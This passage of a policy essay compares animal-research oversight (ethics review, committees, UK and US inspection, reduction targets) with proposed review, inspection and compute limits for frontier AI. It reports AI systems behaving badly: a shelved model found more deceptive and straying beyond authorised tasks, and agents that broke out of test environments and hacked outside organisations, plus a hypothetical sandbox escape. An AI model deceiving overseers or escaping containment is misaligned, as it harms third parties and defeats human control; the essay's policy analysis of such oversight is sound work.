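Azilagbetor and colleagues also point out that a person, unlike an animal, can still decline to join a study after a committee has approved it. People who might be harmed by a frontier AI model are in the animal's position, because they have no chance to refuse before a company trains it.

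### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Universities have long had Institutional Review Boards to protect the people who take part in research. These boards usually don't review AI projects because the projects study algorithms, and under federal rules the boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying new knowledge. In 2020 Stanford University set up a different kind of panel to consider harm to society. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's first year.

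The panel had power because Stanford's institute for human-centred AI released no grant money until the review was complete. Applicants had to submit a statement of the risks their project posed to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and explain how the project's design would reduce them. After the institute had made its initial selection, at least two academics read each statement and scored their concern from one to five. The panel discussed the most worrying cases and could ask for changes, but the institute made the final decision on each grant.

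The panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a further response on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every one. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

These results are encouraging but modest. The people who designed and ran the review also evaluated it, no one had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied for the grant because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The review's influence on a project's design could also be slight. One team wanted to build sensors to detect stress at work, which an employer might use to spy on staff. When the panel asked for specific protections, the researchers offered plans to protect their data but did not address what might happen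 once someone sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the technology's privacy features in all their papers, and the panel accepted that.

The review continued after its trial year, and The Stanford Daily found it still attached to the same institute's grants around 2023. By then other researchers were asking the panel for advice on individual projects, and the review's staff had begun extending it to other fields of engineering and technology. The Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the form applicants fill in, lists four chairs, all Stanford professors. The review still had no basis in law and no required outside member, and it depended on a funder willing to wait.

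That last condition limits how far it applies to frontier AI. The American government could impose animal committees on universities partly because universities needed its grants. The companies that build leading models raise their own money, so a condition attached to research grants would hardly affect them.

### Review inside AI companies

OpenAI has two layers of internal review. Under the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff examines test results and proposed safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The leaders decide, and the board of directors can reverse their decision. The board has a Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee can halt the release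 of a model. This commitment gives the committee some outside backing, although it answers to the board and not to a regulator.

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to release a model with dangerous capabilities. Before a release, they had to share their reasoning with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who own no shares in the company and help choose its directors. The trustees had no vote on a release, but they could influence it through the directors they chose.

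California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose, in their safety frameworks, the internal governance behind their reviews. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law does not require a review committee, an outside member or a vote.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that internal review can stop a release. The company had planned to release the model in October but shelved it after internal tests. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards on alignment, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 28 September). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released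 a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Withholding a leading model for even a few weeks is expensive in such a competitive industry, so the decision was more than a gesture, but it is only one case. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and no law on approvals prevented it from deciding otherwise. The decision also became public less than three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when the company was under unusual scrutiny, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have done the same under less. Shelving a release also does not by itself stop employees from using the model internally.

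### What an AI committee would need

An AI company that wanted a committee as strong as an American animal committee would have to give up some control over its research. The right-hand column below lists the equivalent powers. In two places it goes further than American practice, because evidence on animal committees suggests the American minimum is too weak.

| | American animal committee | Equivalent for a frontier AI company |
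|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal law, or a condition of federal funding | A law that applies however the company is funded |
| Outside members | At least one | At least a third, whom the company cannot dismiss for their votes |
| Access | Protocols, animal rooms and research records | Training plans, test results, records of internal use and the models themselves |
| Power to stop work | Can refuse or suspend an experiment, and managers cannot overrule it | The same power over training and internal use as well as release |
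| Reports to a regulator | Suspensions, and serious faults that the institution fails to correct on time | Refusals, suspensions and serious incidents, within days |

Outside members would be the hardest to find because many people who understand frontier models work for the companies, used to, or own shares in them. A lawyer or a nurse on the committee could ask useful questions but might be unable to judge the answers, as happens to lay members of animal committees. Congress could give the outside members their own technical staff, paid for by a levy on the companies.

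These members would also matter more than they do in a university. An animal committee exists to protect animals in the building, and the vet can go and look at them. An AI committee would mainly protect the public, who would have no one else in the room. (Committees to protect the AI systems themselves are a separate idea.)

Companies would object that outsiders might leak trade secrets. Animal committees handle unpublished research and commercial drug projects under confidentiality rules, so the problem is manageable in principle. But the secrets of a leading AI company are worth far more, so members would need security checks and would probably have to read the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

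Another option is to place the committee outside the company. Sweden made six regional committees compulsory in 1979 instead of requiring one at each institution. Frontier AI has so few developers that one national committee might be able to review all of their largest projects. It would be less likely to favour colleagues, and it would avoid the problem Plous and Herzog found, where the verdict depended on which committee read the protocol. But it would know less about each company's daily work, and that knowledge is the main advantage of a local committee.

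If the committees stayed inside the companies, a regulator could repeat Plous and Herzog's experiment every year by reviewing a sample of protocols again. Azilagbetor and colleagues propose that animal committees publish their decisions and reasons, including refusals, after a delay and without names. There are so few frontier AI developers that leaving out names would not hide much, but a delay of some months would protect most commercial plans. Outsiders could then see how often an AI company's committee changed or refused a project, which they cannot see now.

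### A training run before the committee

Suppose a company wants to spend six weeks training a model, for internal use only, to find and correct faults in the code that trains its other models. Under a system like the American one, the team would first have to submit a protocol. Adapted from the form for animal research, it might cover:

- why the company needs a model with this skill, and why it has to be so large
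- how the team will contain the model, for example by cutting off the internet and recording everything it does
- what safer methods the team considered, such as a model that only suggests changes for a person to make
- whether an existing model could already do the job
- which test results would make the team stop

A designated member reads the protocol and is ready to approve it. An outside member asks for a full meeting, because the model could alter the training of its successors. At the meeting, the committee asks the team to have a person approve every change to the training code and to test the model weekly for attempts to get around its restrictions. The team agrees to both changes, which animal researchers would call refinements.

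The committee must then decide whether the benefit is worth the remaining risk, a step that animal committees often skip. The team says the model will save its engineers thousands of hours. The outside members reply that the company gets that benefit while the public bears much of the risk. The members agree to approve the run for three weeks and to vote again before it may continue.

In the second week an engineer connects the model's test environment to the internet to download software. The engineer means no harm, but the protocol does not allow the connection, just as Utah State's protocol did not allow the method its staff used on the mole rats. The committee's technical staff notice the connection in the records the next morning. A majority votes to suspend the run, and the company has to tell the regulator why. The chief executive cannot restart the run. Work resumes four days later,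 after the staff have closed the connection and checked what the model did while it was open.

The members would be under great pressure during those four days. A university committee that suspends a mouse study has to face an annoyed colleague, but this committee would be leaving thousands of expensive chips idle while a rival caught up. Employees on the committee might worry about their careers and the value of their shares, which is a reason to let the outside members briefly suspend a run on their own. The committee also depends on complete records. If the engineer had switched off the logging first, the members might have learned of the connection only when something went wrong or an inspector came.

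## Inspection by government

Government inspectors are supposed to find what a local committee misses or keeps quiet about. In Britain, they rarely find breaches by visiting. The Home Office confirmed 146 breaches of the rules on animal experiments in 2024, and its inspectors discovered only four of them during audits.

### The British inspectorate

The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, which runs the Home Office's licensing system, had the equivalent of 33.8 full-time staff at the end of 2024, according to the Home Office's annual report for that year. Only 12.2 of them were inspectors. Four of the inspectors worked in the team that oversees audits and investigates suspected breaches, and the rest assessed licence applications. Great Britain had 134 licensed establishments, or about 33 for each inspector in that team.

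Until 2021 each establishment had its own inspector. The Home Office's Animals in Science Regulation Unit then separated licensing from compliance, stopped assigning inspectors to particular establishments and began replacing the old inspections with audits. Under the new system each establishment receives a written report, according to the unit's annual report for 2022.

An audit usually takes one day and involves up to three inspectors. They look at the animal rooms, compare the work with the licences, and check whether the people responsible for care and compliance understand their duties. The unit selects establishments by risk, considering past breaches, the species kept and the kinds of procedure. In 2024 it audited 68 establishments, about half the total. Ten audits were unannounced, and five were remote.

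The reforms have moved slowly. The programme began in 2020, paused in 2022 and restarted in 2023, and the unit expects to keep changing its audits into 2027. It spent £716,508 on consultants in 2023–24. The government promised more full-time inspectors by March 2026. An MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit* argued that such internal reform did not go far enough.

### How breaches come to light

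Establishments reported 101 of the 146 breaches as possible violations. The unit identified another 36 from the notices that scientists must send when an experiment exceeds the limits in its licence. Self-reporting therefore led to 94% of the confirmed cases. In a Commons debate on 3 February 2026, an MP said this could "hardly be described as a robust inspection system" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

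The Home Office regards self-reporting as a sign that an establishment is trying to obey the law. This is reasonable up to a point, since no inspector will be there when a technician finds on a Sunday that a cage has no water. The unit also describes its audits as "primarily supportive", so catching offenders is not their main purpose. But a system that depends on self-reporting cannot show how many breaches go unreported. The Home Office could estimate the number by auditing randomly chosen establishments without notice and comparing what inspectors found with what those establishments had reported.

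The annual number of non-compliance cases depends on how readily people report breaches as well as how often they break the rules. It rose from 122 in 2021 to 175 in 2022. In Parallel Parliament's *Animal Experiments* (2026), the Home Office minister Sarah Jones points out that it fell from 169 in 2023 to 146 in 2024.

Campaigners prefer to count the animals involved, which is no more reliable. The breaches of 2024 involved 22,204 animals, but 15,577 of these were in one building where the temperature and humidity controls failed, and only five of those suffered as a result. The figure for 2023 was 154,094, but Cruelty Free International acknowledges in *Huge increase in reported number of animals harmed* that a single case accounted for 102,775 of them. A better measure, though it still omits unreported breaches, is the number of animals that suffered more than brief, mild pain or distress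 because of a breach. That number fell from 553 in 2023 to 189 in 2024.

### Sanctions and publicity

For a minor breach, an inspector advises the offender on how to avoid repeating it. The next step is a letter of reprimand, which the Home Office can use as evidence if the same person breaks the rules again within five years. The unit can also order retraining, require regular reports, or issue a compliance notice that sets a deadline for fixing the problem. In serious cases it can suspend or revoke a licence, or refer the matter to prosecutors, and a court can then impose a fine or a prison sentence.

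The unit rarely uses the more severe measures on this scale. In 2024 it gave advice 139 times and issued 36 letters of reprimand and two compliance notices. Advice was the only response in 110 of the 146 cases. This may be proportionate, since many breaches were mistakes that harmed no animal, but it gives careless establishments little to fear.

Animal Aid's *Non-compliances reported in the Animals in Science Regulation Unit* goes further and claims, not quite correctly, that nobody has ever been prosecuted for harming a laboratory animal. In 1997 two technicians at Huntingdon Life Sciences, a testing company, pleaded guilty to cruelty after a television documentary showed secret film of staff mistreating beagles. Prosecutors used the general cruelty law, not the 1986 Act.

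The Home Office publishes a summary of each confirmed breach without naming the establishment. Anonymity protects staff from harassment, which was a serious danger in the 1990s, and probably encourages people to report their mistakes. It also prevents patients, donors and students from finding out which university left its animals without water.

### The undercover investigation at Imperial College

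In 2012 an investigator for the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, now Cruelty Free International, took a job in an animal unit at Imperial College London. In April 2013 the group publicly alleged that staff had broken licence conditions, given animals too little anaesthetic and pain relief, and killed some of them incompetently.

Two inquiries followed. Home Office inspectors examined the individual allegations, confirmed a small number of breaches and found most of the claims unsubstantiated. Imperial asked a committee under Steve Brown, who directed a publicly funded mouse genetics centre, to review how it ran its animal research. In December 2013 the committee reported that the college needed better leadership, management, training, supervision and ethical review, and made 33 recommendations. It did not rule on the allegations. Imperial accepted the recommendations and promised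 to reform its local review committee.

Campaigners could fairly claim to have exposed a badly run system, though the college's defenders could reasonably reply that the worst accusations had mostly failed. Someone independent has to check an undercover campaigner's evidence, because the campaigner has a motive to record the worst moments and may misread a procedure. But a person who works in a building for months sees understaffed weekends and poor supervision that a visitor can easily miss.

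Cruelty Free International's *Continued sharp rise in UK cases of non-compliance with laws protecting animals* criticises the Home Office for abandoning the old inspections, but the group's own investigator found the problems in this case while the old system was in force. The new audits at least look directly at management and training, where Brown's committee found the main faults. They would probably work better if more of them were unannounced.

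### American inspection

In the United States, local committees approve experiments, while the Department of Agriculture sends inspectors, many of them vets, to check that research facilities follow the Animal Welfare Act. The law requires at least one inspection of each facility a year, and most visits are unannounced. Britain audited only half its research establishments in 2024 and gave most of those it audited advance notice.

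American inspectors have less power over the research itself. The Act forbids the department to interfere with the design or performance of an experiment. An inspector can cite a laboratory for dirty cages, poor veterinary care or departures from an approved protocol, and the department can then seek a fine or an order to stop the violation. Inspectors can confiscate a suffering animal only if the laboratory no longer needs it for research. The federal government does not license individual projects, so its officials cannot halt one by revoking a licence.

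The department publishes inspection reports that name the facility, which is how outsiders learned about the mole rats at Utah State University. In 2017 it abruptly removed thousands of these records from its website, and Congress later ordered it to restore them. An agency can therefore keep inspecting laboratories while making it much harder for outsiders to learn what its inspectors saw.

Because the American law excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research, the two countries' records are also hard to compare. Of the 22,204 animals in the British breaches of 2024, 21,499 were mice or rats. Another 574 were fish or frogs, which the American law also excludes because it covers only warm-blooded animals. If the same breaches had happened in American laboratories, the department's inspectors would have had authority over at most 131 animals, or 0.6%. Institutions that take federal health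 funding have to protect the excluded animals too, but the funders rely mainly on the institutions' own reports.

### Why an AI inspector needs logs more than rooms

A vet can learn a lot by walking through an animal house. A sick mouse loses weight, and a thermometer shows whether the heating works. A data centre looks the same whether the model running in it is harmless or is breaking into another company's network. An inspector of frontier AI would need access to:

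- training records, which show how much computing power a run used and what data went into it
- the model itself, including a version without safeguards, since a protected version may refuse to do things that it could do
- logs of what AI agents did inside the company and which systems they could reach
- staff, whom the inspector could question without a manager in the room

An inspector who arrived a week after an agent escaped from a test environment would need to examine records and interview staff, because the server room would not show how the escape happened. The network settings would show whether the environment had an internet connection it should not have had. The logs would show what the agent did, in order, and when the company's monitoring first raised an alarm. An engineer might remember warning a manager about the settings a month earlier.

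Unannounced visits matter in animal research because staff who know an inspector is coming can clean the cages the night before. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a permanent right for inspectors to read records that the company cannot alter once they are made.

Undercover campaigners would have trouble repeating the Imperial investigation at an AI company, because leading developers hire selectively and guard their most sensitive work. Outsiders depend more on employees who speak up and on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced the break-outs of summer 2026. In the letter ARI published in September, campaign groups complained that companies had not been fully open about such incidents involving unreleased models.

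### What each inspector could see, demand and stop

Several governments have started setting up some form of inspection for frontier AI. The table compares their powers with those of the two animal inspectorates.

| Inspector | Can see | Can demand | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Home Office | Animal rooms, records and staff | Retraining, reports, and corrections by a deadline | Any licensed work |
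| US Department of Agriculture | Animal rooms and records, but has no authority over most mice and rats | Corrections and fines | Violations of the care rules |
| SAFE AI Act evaluators (draft) | Models before internal use and before release | Compliance with federal safety standards | Release, through the Commerce Secretary |
| European Commission | Documents and models | Information, safety measures and fines | Supply of a model in the EU |
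| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | What a company must open to an audit | Answers to the audit | Nothing directly |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share | Nothing | Nothing |

#### The SAFE AI Act

According to Targeted News Service, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main federal proposals.

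The draft would also require models to meet a federal standard, which evaluators would test them against, whereas SB 53 lets each company set its own. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the federal testing body, could require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight over AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

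In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" and refers to models that broke out and hacked other companies. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, describes the evaluators more mildly as "an outside set of eyes". The sponsors were still asking for comments on the text, so these powers could change before a vote.

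Existing federal testing is much weaker. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes CAISI as a voluntary testing ground. According to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the reviews under the June 2026 executive order are also voluntary and last 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that the order also created a classified government assessment. The public cannot check the results of that assessment. More recently, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

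The timing of disclosure matters, as well as whether it is compulsory. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* objects that the Senate bill of that name would not make companies tell the government about a model before training it or using it internally. MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, argues that without such notice officials can't be confident of learning what companies are building before the public has it. British inspectors of animal experiments don't have this problem, because a scientist must describe each project to the Home Office before it begins.

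#### The European Commission

The European Union has the broadest inspection powers now in force. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models or appoint experts to test them, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

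The summer's break-outs were the first test of these powers. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the Commission's AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Office's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

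A second round of questions covered how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) reports in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* that both companies had answered by 25 November. The Commission's spokesperson would not say how many incidents the companies had reported.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still only assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), and it had not found either company in breach of the law.

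The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, says the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not police tests themselves, but could act once a model had escaped from a test and affected the European market, since Hugging Face has European customers.

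Both readings have some support in the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase is a poor description of a test that a company meant to keep sealed off. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks from development as well as use, so the Commission could treat an escape as a failure of risk assessment. If the companies win this argument, Europe's inspectors will have strong powers over finished products but weak ones over the research that produces them.

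#### Illinois and the UK AI Security Institute

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. Annual audits are more frequent than the Home Office's visits to most British laboratories, but they are infrequent for AI, because a company can train, use and replace several models between audits. The state could assign the auditors itself so that they don't depend on the companies for work.

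The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has technical skill but cannot legally require companies to give it access to their models. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. OpenAI had given the institute access to the models with their safeguards off, and the simulated network had no active defenders. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

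This is good evidence that a government can test frontier models competently when a company cooperates. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the results came out, and the institute could not have delayed the release even if it had objected.

### Secrecy

AI companies could object that inspectors, like outside committee members, might leak trade secrets. An inspector with access to several rival companies would pose a further risk, because they would know things that each company would pay to learn about the others. A law could require security checks, make inspectors wait some years before joining a competitor of a company they had inspected, and let them test models but not copy the weights.

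Confidentiality makes outside scrutiny harder, as campaigners found when they tried to see Newcastle University's licences for experiments on primates. The European Commission's refusal to say how many AI incidents it had learned of suggests that the same could happen with AI. Inspectors could keep technical details secret but publish the number of incidents, their severity, the companies' names and what each inspector ordered. The US Department of Agriculture already publishes much of this about animal laboratories without revealing their research.

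### Skills and pay

James Holt doubted that any inspector could be both independent of a field and competent to judge it, and the same doubt applies to frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's law, accepts that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. It supports letting them design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims.

Inspecting an AI company takes a good deal of expertise, though less than building a leading model. An inspector who could never build one might still notice that a company had skipped a test. People with the expertise to inspect also change employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has gone to the California Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves can bring useful knowledge into government, but an inspector who hopes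 to work for a company later may hesitate to offend it.

Pay makes it harder for a government regulator to hire and keep technical staff. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what a leading AI company can offer. Some people will accept less because they care about the work, but a regulator that depended entirely on them would probably lose many after a year or two.

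Better salaries would cost little in total because there are few companies to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, and suggests that with so few, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Twenty evaluators for each laboratory, at $500,000 a year per evaluator, would cost $50 million a year. That is much less than the cost of building one leading system, and a levy on the companies could pay for it. The European Union has already added a 38-person enforcement team to its AI Office, which is larger than the entire staff of the British animal regulator.

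Funding would not stop evaluators from becoming too close to the people they work beside. The SAFE AI Act would place them inside companies only a few years after the Home Office stopped giving each laboratory its own inspector. Evaluators who stay at one company learn its systems and hear staff gossip, but they may also come to accept the staff's excuses. Congress could reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit by moving evaluators to a different company every year or two and sending a second team, unannounced, to repeat some of their tests.

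## Replacement methods and reduction targets

Licences, review committees and inspections regulate animal experiments on the assumption that they will continue. A replacement method lets researchers answer the same question without using an animal. A reduction target requires a practice to shrink by a set amount, or end, by a set date. Governments have announced several such targets for animal tests since 2016, with mixed results. In autumn 2026 AI developers began to discuss similar limits on their own research.

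### How blood cells replaced rabbits

A contaminated injection can give a patient a dangerous fever, so manufacturers test for contamination before they release a batch of medicine. For decades the standard method was to inject a sample into rabbits' ear veins and take their temperature for three hours. The replacement, the monocyte activation test, mixes the sample with human white blood cells in a dish. Contaminants make the cells release the substances that cause fever, and a technician measures the amount.

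In Europe the change took about thirty years and went through four stages:

1. Development: in 1995 German researchers described a way to detect these contaminants with human blood.
2. Validation: several laboratories tested medicines to which the study's organisers had added known amounts of bacterial toxin. This showed whether the method gave the right answer and whether different laboratories agreed. The EU's validation centre endorsed it in 2006.
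3. Acceptance: in 2010 the European Pharmacopoeia, which sets quality standards for medicines in most of Europe, added the new test. Manufacturers could use it once they had shown that it worked for their own product, or they could carry on with rabbits.
4. Removal: in 2021 the commission in charge of the Pharmacopoeia decided to phase out the rabbit test. It rewrote dozens of texts that relied on the test and deleted the test itself at the start of 2026.

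The rabbit test therefore stayed in the rules for more than 15 years after the alternative was added. Manufacturers already using the rabbit test had little reason to pay for a switch, and might still need it to sell in countries with different rules.

The last two stages have been slow in the United States as well. Congress stopped requiring animal tests for new drugs in December 2022, but the FDA (2026) did not update its regulations until 21 September 2026, when it clarified that companies may use non-animal methods before they try a drug in people. According to RAPS's *Experts say FDA's plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success*, the agency's wider plan had some effect in its first year, but experts saw problems in scaling it up and in getting other countries to accept the same evidence.

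Other regulators are trying to shorten the wait for acceptance. The European Medicines Agency has a pilot scheme, described in its *Voluntary data submission pilot to advance innovative alternatives to animal testing* (2026), that lets developers submit data from non-animal methods and get feedback on them. In October 2026 Britain's national centre for alternatives, NC3Rs, published a list of methods that companies can already use under British rules on medicines and chemicals. According to its *Supporting the use of replacement approaches in regulatory safety assessment*, some methods are listed because they passed an international process, such as that of the OECD, whose test guidelines many countries accept. Others are listed because regulators' guidance already mentions them.

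Scientists disagree about what a new method has to match. NCad, the Dutch government's advisory committee on animal experiments, argues that a method should serve its purpose well, whether or not it reproduces the animal result. This was easy to check for the fever test, because the organisers knew how much toxin they had added. It is much harder to check for a test of whether a chemical causes cancer after years of exposure. Nobody can deliberately expose people to the chemical, so the animal result is often the only available comparison, even if it is a poor guide to what happens in humans.

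### What the British totals count

A second memorial to the brown dog has stood in Battersea Park since 1985. Its inscription says that 19,084 animals suffered and died in British laboratories in 1903 and that 3,497,355 were used in 1984, about 183 times as many. The latest official total, for 2025, is 2.54 million, which is 27% below the 1984 figure and less than half the 1975 figure.

These numbers are not all comparable. The returns under the 1876 Act counted experiments, which the memorial reports as numbers of animals. One animal could be used in several experiments, as the brown dog was, and some of the injected animals never fell ill. Hamilton notes that the old Act covered only living vertebrates, so it excluded octopuses, which are counted now.

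How genetically altered animals are counted matters more. Without the procedures for creating and breeding them, the 2025 total drops to 1.32 million, 62% below the 1984 figure. This comparison is probably fairer than one using the full total, because very few such animals existed in 1984. But a campaigner and a drug company could each cite the same official source for the percentage that suited them.

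A total also gives a mouse and a monkey the same weight. If a laboratory replaced ten monkeys with 500 fish, its count would rise, though many people would call the change an improvement. Changing species can make animals disappear from the statistics. Before the blood-cell test, many manufacturers had replaced rabbits with an extract of horseshoe crab blood, which detects the most common type of fever-causing contaminant. The crabs are invertebrates that British law does not protect, so nobody had to count them.

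A target for the total number of animals used can also make each animal suffer more, because a scientist can often use fewer mice by taking more measurements from each one. A target for severe suffering would address this, but meeting it would barely change the total, because few procedures are severe.

A falling total also does not prove that a policy worked. The number of animal experiments in Britain fell by 35% between 1975 and 1984, when the country had no reduction target and no new law.

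### Targets for ending animal tests

The table compares the main targets of the past decade.

| Target | Who was bound | What it counted | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2016 | Nobody, in law | Safety tests that regulators require | 2025 | The date passed and the tests continued |
| US Environmental Protection Agency, 2019 | The agency itself | Studies on mammals that it requested or funded | A 30% cut by 2025 and an end by 2035 | The next administration dropped the dates; the agency revived the 2035 goal in 2026 |
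| Britain, 2025 | Ministers and regulators, as a matter of policy | Particular tests, and dogs and primates in some drug studies | Various dates from 2025 to 2030 | New institutions and a list of methods in the first year |
| European Union, 2026 | Mainly the Commission and EU agencies | Steps towards ending animal tests of chemicals | No end date | Too early to judge |
| Medicines regulators, October 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | None | Too early to judge |

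In 2016 the Dutch government said it wanted the Netherlands to lead the world in research without animals by 2025. NCad advised that most regulatory safety tests on animals could end by then. But EU rules required many of these tests, so the Netherlands could not abolish them alone. NCad's new advice of September 2026 keeps the aim of a society without animal experiments but sets no end date. *NCad publishes renewed advice on transition towards a society without animal experiments* (2026), by EARA, a European association that supports animal research, welcomes this change but finds much of the advice abstract.

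The American target was more exact. In September 2019 Andrew Wheeler, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), set the dates in a memo. After 2035, any mammal study the agency wanted would need its head's personal approval. Some environmental groups objected that cell tests could miss dangers that animal tests would reveal. Under President Biden the agency left the dates out of its 2021 work plan. It later confirmed that it was no longer working towards them, and the first deadline passed. *Zeldin revives push to phase out animal testing* (Borst, 2026) reports that the present head, Lee Zeldin, has revived the 2035 goal. In June 2026 the agency added more than two dozen methods and tools to its list of alternatives, its first update in five years.

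The agency set this target in a memo, so the next administration could drop it without asking Congress. Because the target covered only mammals, the agency could have met it partly by moving tests to fish or birds.

Britain's strategy of November 2025 is narrower and more practical. It aims to end regulatory tests of skin and eye irritation on animals by the end of 2026, and mouse tests of the strength of botulinum toxin (Botox) in 2027. By 2030 companies should be using at least 35% fewer dogs and primates in certain studies of how drugs move through the body. EARA notes that the strategy names the bodies responsible for each task. The strategy has no legal force, but the Home Office could use its licensing powers to support it, because British law already forbids an animal experiment if a suitable alternative exists.

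The first year was mostly preparation. On 27 November 2026 the government announced that NC3Rs, the national centre for alternatives, would lead a new centre for validating methods and support a new expert committee. A £20 million laboratory for growing miniature human organs also opened in Cambridge. None of this yet shows whether fewer animals are being used, and the official figures for 2025 cannot show the strategy's effect because it appeared when the year was almost over. PETA UK's *The Government Must End Experiments on Animals* calls the strategy historic but warns that it could become "little more than words on paper".

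The EU roadmap grew out of a petition for a Europe without animal testing, which more than 1.2 million people signed. The European Commission responded in 2023 by promising a plan for chemicals, and the EU adopted it in the spring of 2026, according to Humane World for Animals' *EU roadmap on safety testing reinforces shift towards animal-free science*. The roadmap sets out fairly concrete steps, but it does not give the petitioners an end date for animal testing.

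The October 2026 statement came from the International Coalition of Medicines Regulatory Authorities (ICMRA), whose members include the American, British and EU regulators. ICMRA (2026) asks companies and regulators to use alternatives "wherever, and as soon as, possible", and calls ending all animal use in several major kinds of drug study a "long-term goal". *Regulators Agree Animal Testing Should End. Eventually* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026), from a newsletter critical of animal testing, suggests that the most important part may be the section on routine batch tests. Under the statement, regulators should approve animal batch tests only if no other method is at least as good. This could help in countries that still use the rabbit test, but the statement is not binding.

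### Counting the computing power used for training

An AI target would also need something to count, and computing power is the obvious candidate because a large training run needs expensive chips and a company can record how many operations it used. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only to determine which models the law covers, and developers are free to exceed it. A reduction target would turn such a threshold into a limit, which campaigners who want a freeze would set below the next generation of models.

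*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that such a ceiling would work. In it, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A ceiling at California's threshold would have allowed all of those models.

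The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a fixed ceiling *C* allows a company to train a model that would once have needed *C* × *gᵗ* operations. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training data and model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. They estimated that better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or roughly 1.9-fold a year. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations set in 2019 would therefore have allowed, by 2025, a model that would once have needed 4.4 × 10²⁷.

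Patel and Han used small models and fairly easy tests, so the exact rate may not apply to leading systems. They also left out improvements made after pre-training, which suggests the true rate is higher.

Governments could lower the threshold. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has proposed since June that regulation of large developers should begin at 10²⁵ operations. Co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors'. But at the rate Patel and Han found, efficiency gains would cancel out a tenfold reduction in less than four years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each time they would capture more small companies and university laboratories.

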